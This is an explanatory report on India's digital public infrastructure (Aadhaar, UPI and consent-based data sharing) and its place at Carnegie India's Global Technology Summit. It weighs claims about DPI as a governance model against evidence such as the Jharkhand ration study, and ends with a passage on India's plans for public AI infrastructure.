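# Digital public infrastructure as a theme of Carnegie India's Global Technology Summit

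## What is India's digital public infrastructure, and how did it become a theme of the summit?

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems, chiefly for identity, payments and data sharing, on which public bodies and private firms build services. These systems are compared to roads and power lines because many people use the same network, and most of them had no part in building it. India has the best-known examples. Aadhaar is a biometric identity system that gives each enrolled resident a 12-digit number. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) is an instant payment system that lets customers of different banks and apps pay one another. These two systems, along with related ones for documents and consent-based data sharing, are collectively called India Stack.

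Carnegie India is the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Since 2016 it has run the Global Technology Summit, a conference on technology policy, with support from India's Ministry of External Affairs. Ministers, engineers and executives at the summit have repeatedly presented India's digital public infrastructure as a model for other countries. Judging that claim requires some idea of what the systems do, and the official terms explain only a little of that.

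The definition with the most diplomatic weight dates from 2023, when India chaired the G20 group of large economies. Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026), in *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home*, summarise the leaders' declaration as defining DPI as digital systems that public and private actors build on open standards and that deliver services at the scale of a whole society. They add that no Indian statute defines the term. In practice, people tend to define it by example. India's communications minister, in a foreword to TCS's *Reimagining Public Service Delivery*, names Aadhaar, UPI and DigiLocker (an online store for official documents) as the anchors of the Indian network.

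### From bank account to loan

A woman might have an Aadhaar number and a mobile phone but no bank account, and later want a loan for a small business.

Before opening the account, the bank must by law establish who she is. A clerk can do this on paper with photocopies, or the bank can use Aadhaar and check electronically with the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), the statutory body that runs the system and holds its central database. For the Aadhaar check, she gives her number and her consent, then proves the number is hers by pressing a finger to a scanner or typing a one-time code that UIDAI sends to her registered phone. The bank forwards the number with the encrypted fingerprint or the code. If these match UIDAI's records, UIDAI returns a digitally signed file with her name, address, date of birth, gender and photograph. It does not share the fingerprint it has on record.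 Bankers call this procedure eKYC, for electronic "know your customer". The bank still decides whether to accept her as a customer, and it remains responsible for the account, the app and the branch.

Now she buys groceries using UPI. The system belongs to the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a non-profit company whose main shareholders are banks and which operates under the central bank, the Reserve Bank of India. She installs a payment app from her bank or a technology company and links it to her account. The app gives her a UPI ID, which looks something like an email address and stands in for her account number. The shop displays its own UPI ID as a QR code on the counter. She scans the code, types the amount and enters her PIN.

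The app sends her instruction through a partner bank to NPCI's central switch. NPCI looks up the account linked to the shop's address and passes her encrypted PIN to her own bank, which checks it and debits her account. The shop's bank then credits the shop. Both sides see a confirmation within seconds, and the banks settle with each other later. The data sent are two addresses, an amount, an encrypted PIN and a reference number. The app company never holds the money. It supplies the screen, the customer service and the sticker on the counter, and it competes for users with other apps, though customers of different apps can all pay one another.

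Some months later she applies for the loan. She has no credit history, but her bank has a record of money coming in and going out. The lender can get that record through an account aggregator, a company that the Reserve Bank licenses to carry financial records on a customer's instruction. The lender files a request stating which records it wants, what for, and how long it will keep them, for example twelve months of statements for one loan decision. She approves or refuses the request on her phone. If she approves, the aggregator forwards her signed electronic consent to her bank. The bank encrypts the statements so that only the lender can open them, and sends them through the aggregator, which cannot read them. The lender then applies its own credit model and, if it approves the loan, provides the money. If she later withdraws her consent, future transfers stop, but the lender still has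 the records it already received.

The word "public" covers different arrangements here. Identity depends on a state database, and payments depend on a switch operated by NPCI, a bank-owned company. For data sharing, the public contribution is mostly a licence and a common message format, and private companies do almost everything else. Rajkotwala and Jadhav draw a similar line between statutory systems such as Aadhaar, which rest on legislation, and hybrid ones such as UPI, which non-profit companies run with the state's endorsement but no statute of their own. NPCI is unusual even among the hybrids because it writes UPI's rules, standards and transaction limits while also promoting its own payment app, BHIM, on the same network.

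The woman in the example also needed a basic bank account, an Aadhaar number and a mobile phone before any of this could start. *India Stack*, a set of slides by Jain from 2016, shows the whole structure resting on these three things. A government campaign had been opening the bank accounts since 2014. Someone without a phone cannot easily take the second or third step.

### How large the systems are

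According to the same slides, Aadhaar had issued 1,058 million numbers by 2016, after about five and a half years, and could authenticate 100 million transactions a day. Enrolments have since reached nearly 1.4 billion, according to the official release that Rajkotwala and Jadhav cite. That figure doesn't measure how often people use their numbers or how often a check fails.

UPI started later and grew faster. It completed ten years in August 2026. Founding Fuel's *Lessons from India’s tortuous path to make tech work for the people*, written around the end of 2019, reported that UPI passed a billion transactions a month that October and reached 1.3 billion in December. UPI now handles nearly 49 per cent of the world's real-time digital payment transactions and is live in more than eight countries, including Singapore, France and the United Arab Emirates, according to a government fact sheet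 that IANS covered in June 2026 in *India Emerges as Global Leader in Digital Infrastructure* (2026). The 49 per cent is a share of the number of instant payments, which exclude card payments. The share by value could be quite different, since people use UPI for vegetables and bus fares as well as for rent.

### The summit and Nandan Nilekani

The first summit took place in Bengaluru, India's software capital, on 6 and 7 December 2016. Shivnath Thukral, then Carnegie India's managing director, described it in *In conversation with Shivnath Thukral, MD, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, India* (2017) as the first major event of a "tech forum" that would bring together companies, policy people and government decision-makers. Carnegie India's accounts of the ministry's role differ. *2016 Global Technology Summit* (2016) describes the ministry as supporting the first edition, whereas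 *Global Technology Summit 2026* (2026), the website for the tenth edition, describes it as a co-host from the start.

The summit combines speeches, panels and on-stage interviews with closed, off-the-record sessions. Carnegie India's *Report 2025* (2025) counts 2,002 people attending in person over two public days in April 2025, the most for any edition up to then, with 98 speakers and more than 180 participants in the closed discussions. According to an official statement reported in IANS's *India to host 10th edition of Global Technology Summit from Dec 2* (2026), the December 2026 summit is due to have ten closed sessions, more than 25 public ones, and over 350 speakers and participants from more than 20 countries.

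In 2024, Carnegie India held a smaller companion event, the Innovation Dialogue, instead of a full summit. The dialogue focuses on the technical side of policy questions, according to Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit*. According to Asianet Newsable's *Carnegie India to host Global Tech Summit ahead of AI Impact Summit* (2025), a second dialogue followed on 11 December 2025 as an official preliminary to the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February 2026.

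Nandan Nilekani is perhaps the clearest link between the infrastructure and the summit. He co-founded Infosys, one of India's largest software companies, and is now its chairman. In between, he was the founding chairman of UIDAI and led Aadhaar through its first years. He still takes on government work. IANS's *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered* (2026) identifies him as head of a task force on reforming the National Testing Agency's exams. His keynotes at the 2023 and 2025 summits were both largely about artificial intelligence.

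### Aadhaar and UPI before the label

The early summits discussed these systems separately and by name. A month before the first summit, an essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2016) described Aadhaar authentication as a possible foundation for services that require strangers to trust one another, and UPI, then a few months old, as a way to make India less dependent on cash. That same month, November 2016, the government withdrew most of the country's banknotes by value, a step known as demonetisation, which pushed many people towards digital payment.

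The clearest evidence comes from the second edition. Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit 2017 Agenda* (2017) includes a panel on financial technology for "the underserved", which was to examine how eKYC, UPI and eSign, an electronic signature service, would affect financial services after demonetisation. The next morning J. Satyanarayana, then chairman of UIDAI, gave a talk on technology and governance that covered biometrics and digital payments, among other topics. Neither the phrase "digital public infrastructure" nor Nilekani's name appears on the agenda.

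Participants at the 2017 summit also discussed what India could learn from other countries. The opening covered how Japanese expertise could help India. A panel on innovation discussed how India might benefit from other societies' habits, and another, on technology in government, included a speaker from Estonia's e-Governance Academy. By 2023, panels were discussing how other countries could adopt what India had built.

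People were describing these systems as a kind of public works before the term "digital public infrastructure" became settled. At the end of 2019, Founding Fuel was calling them "public infrastructure" open to charities, government and business. Carnegie India's *2020 Global Technology Summit* (2020) still listed data and digital payments as separate subjects among its five sub-themes.

The table sets out seven of the ten editions. The summit also took place in 2019, 2021 and 2022.

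| Date and place | Theme | DPI or its components | Main speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 December 2016, Bengaluru | The Future of India's Digital Economy | Carnegie essay on Aadhaar and UPI the month before | Entrepreneurs, technologists and academics |
| 7–8 December 2017 | — | Panel on eKYC, eSign and UPI; talk by UIDAI's chairman | S. Jaishankar (then foreign secretary), J. Satyanarayana |
| 17–19 December 2018, Bengaluru | Technology and Society: Getting the Balance Right | Absent from the theme | Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, A. Gitesh Sarma |
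| Five days from 14 December 2020 | Five sub-themes | Data and digital payments as sub-themes | — |
| 4–6 December 2023, New Delhi | Geopolitics of Technology | Eight items on 5 December alone | S. Jaishankar (now external affairs minister), Nandan Nilekani, Amitabh Kant, Pramod Varma |
| 10–12 April 2025, New Delhi | Sambhavna ("possibilities") | Sessions on a DPI marketplace, adoption abroad and climate | S. Jaishankar, Nandan Nilekani, Piyush Goyal |
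| 2–4 December 2026, New Delhi | Pravaah ("flow") | No track with DPI in its name | S. Jaishankar |

The row for 2018 follows FORCE's *Global Technology Summit held with focus on “Technology and Society*, an Indian defence magazine's report of that edition.

### December 2023 and after

India's G20 presidency turned a set of Indian systems into an international category. The summit's organisers gave this explanation themselves in Carnegie India's *2023 Global Technology Summit* (2023), where the description of a panel called "Globalizing DPI" credits the presidency with spreading the terminology and supplying a common framework for other governments. The summit opened less than three months after G20 leaders adopted their declaration.

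The summit's second day, 5 December, was largely about DPI. Of the 21 items on that day's programme, seven have the term in their titles, and an eighth was a discussion of *The Third Way*, a book on India's data governance by the lawyer Rahul Matthan. Four of the day's seven panels were about DPI. The programme also included sessions on biotechnology, critical minerals and data protection law, and a video message from the defence minister, but no other subject took up nearly as much of it.

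The sessions covered the design, deployment and economics of digital public infrastructure. Pramod Varma, the former chief architect of Aadhaar and India Stack, spoke on design choices. A panel on adoption included Singapore's monetary authority and the World Bank, and other panels included aid agencies, Sierra Leone's communications minister, the head of NPCI and several companies. Two sessions dealt with the business and economic case, which suggests the organisers did not think private firms were convinced yet.

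The same worry came up in April 2025. Carnegie India's *2025 Global Technology Summit* (2025) describes a panel titled "DPI: The New Marketplace." Its premise was that businesses had hesitated to invest because they could not see how to make money from systems that seemed to serve governments, but that this had begun to change.

In another 2025 panel, "DPI in Action", officials from the Dominican Republic, Malawi, Uganda and Nigeria discussed adoption in developing countries. Noureddine Boutayeb, who heads a Moroccan education foundation, gave the most concrete example, Morocco's digital identity system, which had 22 million people enrolled. He credited India's model as an inspiration. According to Carnegie India, the system had helped bring free medical coverage to 11 million people since the national rollout in 2022.

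The climate session applied the concept most broadly. It paired Brazil's Rural Environmental Registry, in which landowners must map their property and the forest they preserve, with Indian plans for a shared digital layer across the electricity grid, which could, for example, let households sell power to one another. Both involve a common platform on which others build, as Aadhaar and UPI do, but neither is an identity, payment or bank-data system, so the term has become fairly broad.

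In 2026 DPI was no longer a headline theme of the summit. The four tracks are AI at Scale, Strategic Technology Partnerships, Security & Geopolitics, and Digital Governance & Society. According to Carnegie India's announcement, *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026), the focus is on consolidating partnerships while countries rearrange their supply chains. Jaishankar's address on 3 December covered AI and the spread of power, according to Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026), and India's need for trusted partnerships, according to Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026).

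Track names are weak evidence that the theme has receded. The 2025 summit's title didn't include DPI either, but at least five of its session titles did. A DPI panel would fit well under Digital Governance & Society.

Attendees also discussed the subject outside the sessions. Lauren Piper of the research firm Rhodium Group told a reporter that India had done an impressive job on its digital ecosystem, according to IANS's *India has done remarkable job in building digital, local capacities* (2026). Kunal Walia, a partner at the consultancy Dalberg Advisors, was less positive. In Webindia123's *Sustainable funding models needed to support India's digital public infrastructure* (2026), Walia said that philanthropy, technical assistance and government money had largely paid for India's early DPI development. Running costs are now rising with fraud and cyberattacks. "The question really is who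 pays for that," Walia said, and one option under discussion was to charge the organisations that use the systems.

### Who backs the event

Some of the philanthropies that promote DPI also support the summit. Tata Trusts was the philanthropy partner for the 2025 edition. The "knowledge partners" that Carnegie India lists include the Gates Foundation and three bodies closely involved in DPI: Co-Develop, a fund that helps countries adopt it; the Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure, which advises governments on it; and EkStep Foundation, an Indian non-profit that began in education. The "summit partners" were companies, including Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mastercard, IBM, Salesforce and Tata Consultancy Services.

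People from several of these partners spoke or moderated sessions at the summit. Shankar Maruwada, chief executive of EkStep, which Nilekani co-founded, spoke on DPI in education in 2023 and moderated "DPI in Action" in 2025. Varma was co-chair of the Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure when he gave his 2023 talk. A Gates Foundation manager moderated one of the 2023 DPI panels, and a colleague spoke on another. Co-Develop's chief executive, C. V. Madhukar, moderated the marketplace panel in 2025. Three of its five panellists worked for summit partners Microsoft, Mastercard and Tata Consultancy Services.

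The same people also meet elsewhere. The programme for *Building Population-Scale Digital Public Infrastructure for AI* (2026), a session at the AI Impact Summit, lists Maruwada as moderator of a panel with Nilekani and a president from the Gates Foundation. Thukral ran Carnegie India at the time of the first summit, chaired a session for Facebook at the second, and sat on the "Globalizing DPI" panel for Meta in 2023.

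So people who designed these systems, fund their spread or sell services on top of them played a large part in presenting DPI at the summit, and the case in favour was likely to get the fuller hearing. These ties are not evidence that any partner bought a session or chose a speaker, or that an official from Malawi or Uganda is wrong about a system at home. At one session on adopting DPI around the world, however, according to ThePrint's *Global Technology Summit*, worries about sovereignty and security dominated, and most of the panellists urged caution about building such technology into their national infrastructure.

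## Why is it presented as a model for governing technology, and does the case hold?

A country can copy India's payment system without copying how India regulates companies. But proponents at the summit have made the bigger claim that systems like this one show a new way to regulate. In what they call the DPI approach, the state writes some of its rules into shared code that every company has to use, and companies build what they like on top.

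### The DPI approach and *The Third Way*

Massally, Matthan and Chaudhuri set out the idea in *What is the DPI Approach?* (May 2023), about halfway through India's G20 presidency, to give diplomats and negotiators a language for discussing it. All three had a stake in the subject: Keyzom Massally ran digital programmes at the UN Development Programme, Rahul Matthan is a technology lawyer who has advised India's finance ministry on DPI, and Rudra Chaudhuri was director of Carnegie India and so ran the summit.

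Massally and colleagues first object to how governments buy technology. A government that wants an identity or payment system usually hires a vendor, gets one large closed product, and then depends on that vendor for every small upgrade. They want governments to settle on common protocols instead, so that many suppliers can connect to the same system. They also want data to stay with whoever already holds it, and private firms to supply most of what the public sees.

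Massally and colleagues' more unusual proposal for supervision is to build legal obligations into the architecture, so that a firm complies by taking part. Normally a company reads the law and tries to comply, and a regulator checks afterwards. Under the proposal, a regulator who wants a different outcome can change the protocol, which they expect to work more directly than a new regulation. They accept that such systems can exclude and surveil people. They also worry that powerful companies could capture the standards, so they would leave the specifications to independent technical bodies.

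Matthan's book *The Third Way* (2023) makes the same case at length. He discussed it on stage at the December 2023 summit with Nilekani and the Carnegie Endowment's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Matthan argues that American technology companies set the rules themselves through their terms of service and product design, while Europe writes detailed laws that tend to arrive late and that rich companies can best afford to follow. In his account, India's third way keeps the law to general principles and puts the specifics into protocols.

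China is hard to classify here. The legal scholar Anu Bradford treats it as a separate model, but Matthan, in *The Third Way*, a newspaper column with the book's title, groups it with the United States because both leave regulation to technology companies. He conceded to the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, in *Rahul Matthan on AI, Privacy, and Digital Public Infrastructure*, that the Chinese government has a lot of say in what those companies' platforms do, which seems a rather large difference between the two countries.

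Matthan's best example of the Indian way is the sound box, a small speaker on market stalls that announces each UPI payment in the shopkeeper's language. Nobody needed permission to build it, since it only reads out a confirmation that the protocol already produces. Rajagopalan answered that this freedom applies only to those already admitted to the system, because the Reserve Bank still decides who may be a bank, run a payment service or lend. Matthan largely agreed, and said that DPI is aimed at very small businesses. That is a fair defence of UPI as development policy, but it gives less support to the claim about governing technology, which is mostly about large firms.

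### What code can and cannot enforce

Consent to data sharing shows how software can enforce a legal rule. India's 2023 data protection act requires consent to be free, specific and informed, and lets people withdraw it. In a paper process, a lender can meet that requirement with a clause deep in a loan form, and a careless bank employee can release statements without any consent. In the account aggregator system in the loan example, the aggregator digitally signs a record of what the woman approved. Her bank's software checks for that signature and sends nothing without it, and no clerk can waive the check.

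| Legal requirement | What the software does | What the software cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | Requires a list of records, a purpose and a time limit | Judge whether the lender needs all those records |
| Informed consent | Shows her the request | Tell whether she understood it |
| Free consent | Waits for her approval | Tell whether she could afford to refuse |
| Use only for the stated purpose | Attaches the purpose to the signed consent | See what the lender does after opening the file |
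| Withdrawal | Stops future transfers | Retrieve or delete the lender's copies |

Matthan acknowledged to Rajagopalan that consenting properly to a modern data service would take more information than anyone can absorb, and that people use hundreds of services. So the code enforces only the recorded approval, which was always the easiest part of consent to check, and the rest still requires inspectors and courts. The same limits will apply more widely as the model spreads. Carnegie India's account of a 2025 panel describes data protection rules that would build on the account aggregators by creating "consent managers" for other kinds of data.

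Matthan gave Kavitha Iyer a stronger example in *Data Breach Is A Fact Of Life In An Increasingly Digital World* (2023). Aadhaar's designers let outside users check only whether a given number belongs to a given name, and the system answers yes or no. They could have let users search the database for a person, but that would also have shown them other people's records. Every service built on Aadhaar inherits the yes-or-no restriction, so companies have no search function to misuse.

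This improves privacy, but only the basic check is limited to a "yes or no" answer. The eKYC procedure that banks use also returns a name, address and photograph. UIDAI does search its own database whenever someone enrols, to make sure the person isn't already in it. The design protects people much better from the companies and departments that query Aadhaar than from UIDAI, which runs it.

### The economic case

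*The Economic Case for Digital Public Infrastructure* (Gupta and Rai, 2024), written for Carnegie India, sets out the economic arguments from the 2023 summit. A firm that builds on a shared system can reach everyone already connected to it without building its own network. Small firms can therefore compete with large ones, and customers get more services to choose from. Links between national systems, such as the one between UPI and Singapore's PayNow, extend the market across borders.

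Gupta and Rai compare DPI to GPS, the American satellite system on which private companies built navigation and many other services. The comparison explains well why firms would build on something they don't own. It is less useful for explaining who pays, which they hardly discuss. American taxpayers fund GPS, and it costs them nothing when one more phone receives the signal. Each additional UPI payment, however, uses bank servers and adds to the work of customer service and fraud control, so costs rise as more people use the system.

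They name two obstacles to private investment. The first is that companies want predictable rules and some idea of risk and revenue before committing. The second is that networks become more useful as more people join, so they tend towards monopoly, which is bad for the small businesses that DPI is supposed to help.

At the 2025 summit, Nilekani said that UPI had created $150 billion in market value, according to Carnegie India. Heba Shams of Mastercard also said there that the number of credit cards had doubled between 2016 and 2020, after Aadhaar was introduced, according to ThePrint's *Digital Public Infrastructure should be citizen-centric, user-friendly, and accessible*. But Aadhaar enrolment began in 2010, and the doubling coincided with demonetisation and the growth of online shopping. Shams's remark is better evidence that a card company sees DPI as good for business than that Aadhaar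 caused the increase.

Carnegie India's report on that summit recommended that governments consider independent accreditation and more open procurement, so that the parties can trust one another. It also recommended that they judge DPI by results such as economic growth, welfare and climate resilience, whereas earlier discussions had focused on technical design. Finally, it recommended that they give private firms a clear business case and fix the procurement problems that deter them. These recommendations are sensible but fairly general; for example, the report doesn't name who would do the accrediting.

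The officials on the "DPI in Action" panel named more specific problems, including unsustainable funding, systems that don't work together, and dependence on vendors, which the DPI approach is supposed to end. The marketplace panel wanted companies involved earlier, as co-creators of the systems. Vyjayanti Desai of the World Bank said that governments don't bring companies in often enough, even when designing digital identity. Involving them earlier may produce better systems, but it would also give them a say in the base layer, where Massally and colleagues feared capture.

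### Food rations in Jharkhand

India's ration shops provide the best evidence on what happens when code enforces a rule. The public distribution system sells subsidised grain to about 800 million people through local dealers, some of whom steal part of it. Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, began requiring a fingerprint match against Aadhaar before a dealer could record a sale.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studied the change with a randomised experiment. Of 132 blocks (administrative areas below the district), 87 got the fingerprint requirement first and the other 45 served as a control group until May 2017. The economist Jean Drèze and colleagues examined the numbers in a critical reply, *Balancing corruption and exclusion*.

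In early 2017 about 20 per cent of the grain was leaking in the control areas, and at most 3 per cent of ration cards were fake. The fingerprint requirement did not reduce the leakage, but it made rations harder to collect, and some people, especially the more vulnerable, lost them. Many dealers gave customers less than their due, which was a bigger problem than impostors and one that a fingerprint check does not prevent.

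In July 2017 the state also used the new digital records to cut dealers' supplies, a step known as reconciliation. According to the records, the average dealer in the 87 blocks should have had more than 7.7 tonnes of undistributed grain, about a month's supply, so the state sent less. But many dealers had already disposed of some or all of it. Supplies fell by about 38 per cent on average, and households bore roughly half of the cut. In the first month an additional 1.6 million people, 13 per cent of beneficiaries, got no ration. The state dropped the policy within four months and brought it back in August 2018.

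Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. They also argue that fingerprint records made reconciliation possible, and that starting afresh, without charging dealers for old stocks, might have cut theft without hurting households. Drèze calls the fingerprint stage "pain without gain" and the fresh-start argument speculative. He is right that the randomised comparison found no fall in leakage. Leakage fell when reconciliation began, but reconciliation reached both groups of blocks, so the estimate relies mainly on comparing leakage before and after. Most of the effect had faded within three months.

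Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that people had not linked to Aadhaar, and described them as fake. The state gave totals ranging from 300,000 to 1.16 million. According to The Wire, the study found that close to 88 per cent of the deleted cards belonged to genuine households. Nilekani has credited benefit payments made through DPI with saving the government $41 billion. Any savings estimate that counted Jharkhand's cancelled cards as prevented fraud would be too high.

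Asked about people denied food, Matthan told Iyer that many early cases involved people who had only just enrolled or whose number was not yet linked to their ration card. He said almost everyone now has an Aadhaar number, and the system allows other checks, such as a code sent to a phone or an offline QR code. The study is nearly ten years old, and failure rates may well have fallen since. But Matthan describes protocols as binary, with no room for shades of grey, and in Jharkhand that rigidity contributed to the harm. Drèze gives the example of a widow whose worn fingerprints the scanner cannot read. Her dealer used to give her rice anyway, but after reconciliation he would have had to do so at his own expense.

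### The limits the Supreme Court set

In August 2017 India's Supreme Court held that privacy is a fundamental right. In September 2018 it upheld Aadhaar by four to one and allowed the state to require it for welfare benefits and income tax. The court struck down the provision that had let private companies use Aadhaar authentication, along with the orders that made people link their bank accounts and phone numbers to it. It also cut the time for keeping authentication records from five years to six months, and ruled that no child could be denied a benefit for lack of an Aadhaar number. The dissenting judge, D. Y. Chandrachud, would have struck down the whole act. In 2019 Parliament let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again for customers who volunteer it.

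These limits had to come from law, because Aadhaar's software can authenticate a person for a phone company as easily as for a ration office. Matthan similarly says that anyone could technically run an authentication, and that whether the government allows it is a separate issue. So India relied on judges and an ordinary statute for perhaps the most important privacy question, after more than a billion people had enrolled.

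He replies that the privacy ruling changed how government behaves. Officials now ask him whether a plan meets "the Puttaswamy test", named after the retired judge who brought the case. At least one hotel has asked him for another document because UIDAI has become stricter about how businesses store Aadhaar numbers. He says he almost always refuses to give his own number and gets away with it, though he admits that being a lawyer with a slightly scary reputation may help. Rajagopalan, who lives in the United States, said her Indian bank had wanted her to get an Aadhaar number.

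### Two apps and a 30 per cent cap

Two apps handled most UPI transactions in October 2026, although UPI was supposed to keep payments competitive. Walmart-owned PhonePe had 45.1 per cent of transactions by volume and Google Pay had 31.9 per cent, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026). Their combined share was 77 per cent, down from 85.1 per cent two years earlier.

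NPCI announced a cap of 30 per cent per app in November 2020. It has extended the deadline twice, to 31 December 2026, and people aware of the matter told the newspaper that a third extension is likely. An app over the limit would have to stop signing up new users, but existing users could keep making payments.

PhonePe's founders say the concern is misplaced. Sameer Nigam, the chief executive, argued that his company's share deters nobody, since 450 million people use UPI and another 600 million have yet to join. Rahul Chari, the technology chief, said that customers can easily switch apps, so a failure at one need not stop payments. Matthan makes a similar point about UPI's design. He found that most people in Brazil use the Pix payment system through their own bank's app, whereas an Indian customer can link almost any app to any bank.

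This reply is partly convincing. Someone who leaves PhonePe can still pay all the same people, unlike someone who leaves a social network, and the two leading companies have lost market share. But they still handle more than three-quarters of the traffic after ten years of open protocols. The cap is also a rule that code could enforce, since every payment passes through NPCI's switch, but NPCI has held back for six years for commercial and practical reasons, including the trouble enforcement might cause users.

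### Sovereignty and security

The 2023 panel on adoption abroad raised a different problem. ThePrint's *Concerns about sovereignty, security dominate conversation on digital public infra* quotes Sopnendu Mohanty, then chief fintech officer at Singapore's monetary authority, as saying that a government finds it hard to adopt another country's infrastructure as part of its own. Officials have to ask what the components are and what risks they bring. Singapore had already linked its payment system to UPI, so his comment was hardly a sign of hostility to India.

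Shalini Kapoor of Amazon Web Services replied that technology could solve the problem, for example with encryption keys that protect a country's data. Rohini Srivathsa of Microsoft also pointed to better user control through the cloud. Both companies sell such services. Encryption can stop a foreign supplier from reading the data, but not from withdrawing the service or raising the price.

Massally and colleagues argue, more convincingly, that a country should adopt the principles and build its own version. This addresses much of Mohanty's worry, but it requires skilled engineers and capable regulators, and Massally and colleagues acknowledge that training for both is still ad hoc. Jonathan Marskell of the World Bank also warned on the panel that countries that go fully digital too quickly will leave many people out.

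### Who pays

At the December 2026 summit, Kunal Walia asked who would pay to run these systems once the early grants end. According to Webindia123, he counted institutions and governance among the costs, as well as servers, and said the growing use of AI made the question more pressing. Any charge would also have to keep the systems accessible.

India has been trying to answer this for UPI. In August 2026 Parliament made it possible to charge shops for UPI payments (Business Today, *The Rs 606 problem*, 2026). A month later a steering committee set the fee at 0.4 per cent on payments to merchants above ₹2,000, capped at ₹300 (Business Standard, *Next phase for UPI*, 2026). The fee would start on 15 October, and smaller purchases and transfers between individuals would stay free (Hindustan Times, *UPI volumes will largely remain intact despite new MDR rollout*, 2026). Business Standard's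 *Higher-than-expected 40 bps UPI fee set to boost fintech earnings* (2026) estimated that the fee was likely to affect only about 4 per cent of merchant transaction volume.

Even this narrow charge had still not begun by 30 November. A week before the charge was due to start, the government was considering a delay of a few months, according to a Reuters report in VCCircle's *India considers delaying UPI payment fee rollout* (2026). The delay also affects competition, because smaller apps were expected to spend the fee income on winning customers from PhonePe and Google Pay. One person familiar with NPCI's thinking told Business Standard that the decision on the market-share cap would have been easier with the fee in place.

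## How was the model extended to artificial intelligence?

Nandan Nilekani proposed extending the model to AI on the opening day of the December 2023 summit, in a keynote titled "Digital Public Intelligence: What Comes Next for DPIs and AI in India?" According to The Sociable's *'Digital public infrastructure is re-christened as digital public intelligence'* (2023), he told the audience that "we have re-christened" digital public infrastructure as digital public intelligence, by which he meant DPI combined with AI. The old name remained in use, but the Indian government now similarly describes AI as the next technology to follow the path of Aadhaar and UPI.

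### Better services and shared inputs

Nilekani argued that AI would build on the progress India had made with DPI by making services simpler and knowledge easier to reach. *Unlocking India's Potential with AI* (Nilekani and Bhojwani, 2023), an essay from the same month, gives the example of a welfare form. Someone who cannot read depends on another person to fill it in and to find out whether she is eligible. Software that speaks her language could help with both.

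Nilekani's examples in the keynote were of this kind. Hello UPI lets people make payments by speaking in a regional language. Kisan e-Mitra is a chatbot that answers farmers' questions and complaints about PM-Kisan, a scheme that pays them directly. Schools were using AI to help teach languages, and software had translated 20,963 judgments for the Supreme Court. That count doesn't measure the accuracy of the translations, and a wrong word in a judgment can matter a good deal. Nilekani said AI should augment people, not replace them.

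Nilekani also made a rather different proposal, according to IT Voice's *Nandan Nilekani clarifies the significance of prioritizing data over models in AI*. He said India was short of text, audio and local data in its own languages. He wanted the country to organise such data so that any model could use it, and to adapt open-source models instead of spending too long building new ones. This is an argument for public AI infrastructure, meaning AI computing power, data, models or tools supplied as shared resources under public rules.

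Speakers tend to treat the two ideas as one, but either can exist without the other. A farmers' chatbot can run on a rented American model, and a start-up can use subsidised chips to build something unrelated to Aadhaar or UPI. The 2023 summit covered both. On its last day, according to Carnegie India, an Intel vice president spoke on computing power for AI, and Tanuj Bhojwani, Nilekani's co-author, spoke on an AI strategy built on India's strengths.

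### The reality check of April 2025

Nilekani's next summit keynote, on 11 April 2025, was called "AI: A Reality Check". He still thought India was uniquely placed to combine its DPI with AI, according to Rediff Money's *India's DPI & AI* (2025). But he now spent much more time on why this would be hard.

His main worry was error. People intend to give AI decisions that humans used to make, but they forgive machines less readily. Entrepreneur India quotes him comparing this with driving, where people accept hundreds of thousands of road deaths, but one death caused by an autonomous car can set its maker back two years. Companies are cautious because a bad answer can damage their brand. He thought using AI was harder still in the public sector, because departments hold their data separately and have to keep the public's trust. Carnegie India (2025) summarised his advice as choosing narrowly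 defined uses that add to people's skills, and reaching people on mobile phones through voice and video.

He also said AI would succeed in India only if it cost "one rupee per inference", where an inference is one run of a trained model, such as answering one question. WebJosh's *AI turning out harder to implement at scale than thought* added that only systems with few parameters were that cheap.

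He said "we should not be losing sleep" over the lack of Indian AI models, according to Business Today's *'India won't lag behind in AI...'* (2025). In a keynote the next day, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the electronics and IT ministry, said he wanted to build AI into India's DPI, including as software agents that carry out tasks for people. He also listed the chips and datasets that the government was making available.

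### Applications before chips

In 2026 Nilekani turned this preference into a national strategy. At the AI Impact Summit in February, he called spreading AI "a different ballgame" from building models and said India had experience of taking digital systems to a whole population, according to Outlook India's *AI's Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026). At an economic policy forum in August, he said Western companies were concentrating on larger models, more chips and more data centres, but "infrastructure eventually gets commoditised", so the value would move to applications. India could then become "the AI use-case capital of the world", according to IANS's *India Set to Lead AI Revolution Through Real-World Apps* (2026). In October he added that many more chips would come and that AI was not a winner-take-all technology, IANS reported.

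Infosys, which Nilekani chairs, earns its money by applying technology for clients, so it would benefit from this future, though that doesn't make him wrong. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible for IT, also wants India to lead in applications, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. But Vaishnaw is hedging, because he also said the government was finalising a roadmap for an Indian-designed AI chip.

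### What the IndiaAI Mission provides

The government's main programme for public AI infrastructure is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about ₹104 billion over five years. The Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), an official paper from just before the AI Impact Summit, presents the mission as a continuation of UPI and Aadhaar. The table also includes Bhashini, a government translation and speech platform that is older than the mission.

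| Resource | What is available | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 38,231 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, as of March 2026; 10,000 more to come | About ₹65 per GPU-hour on average |
| Data | 7,541 datasets on the AIKosh platform, as of February 2026 | Shared national platform |
| Language tools | Bhashini, with more than 36 languages and 350 AI models | More than 450 active customers |
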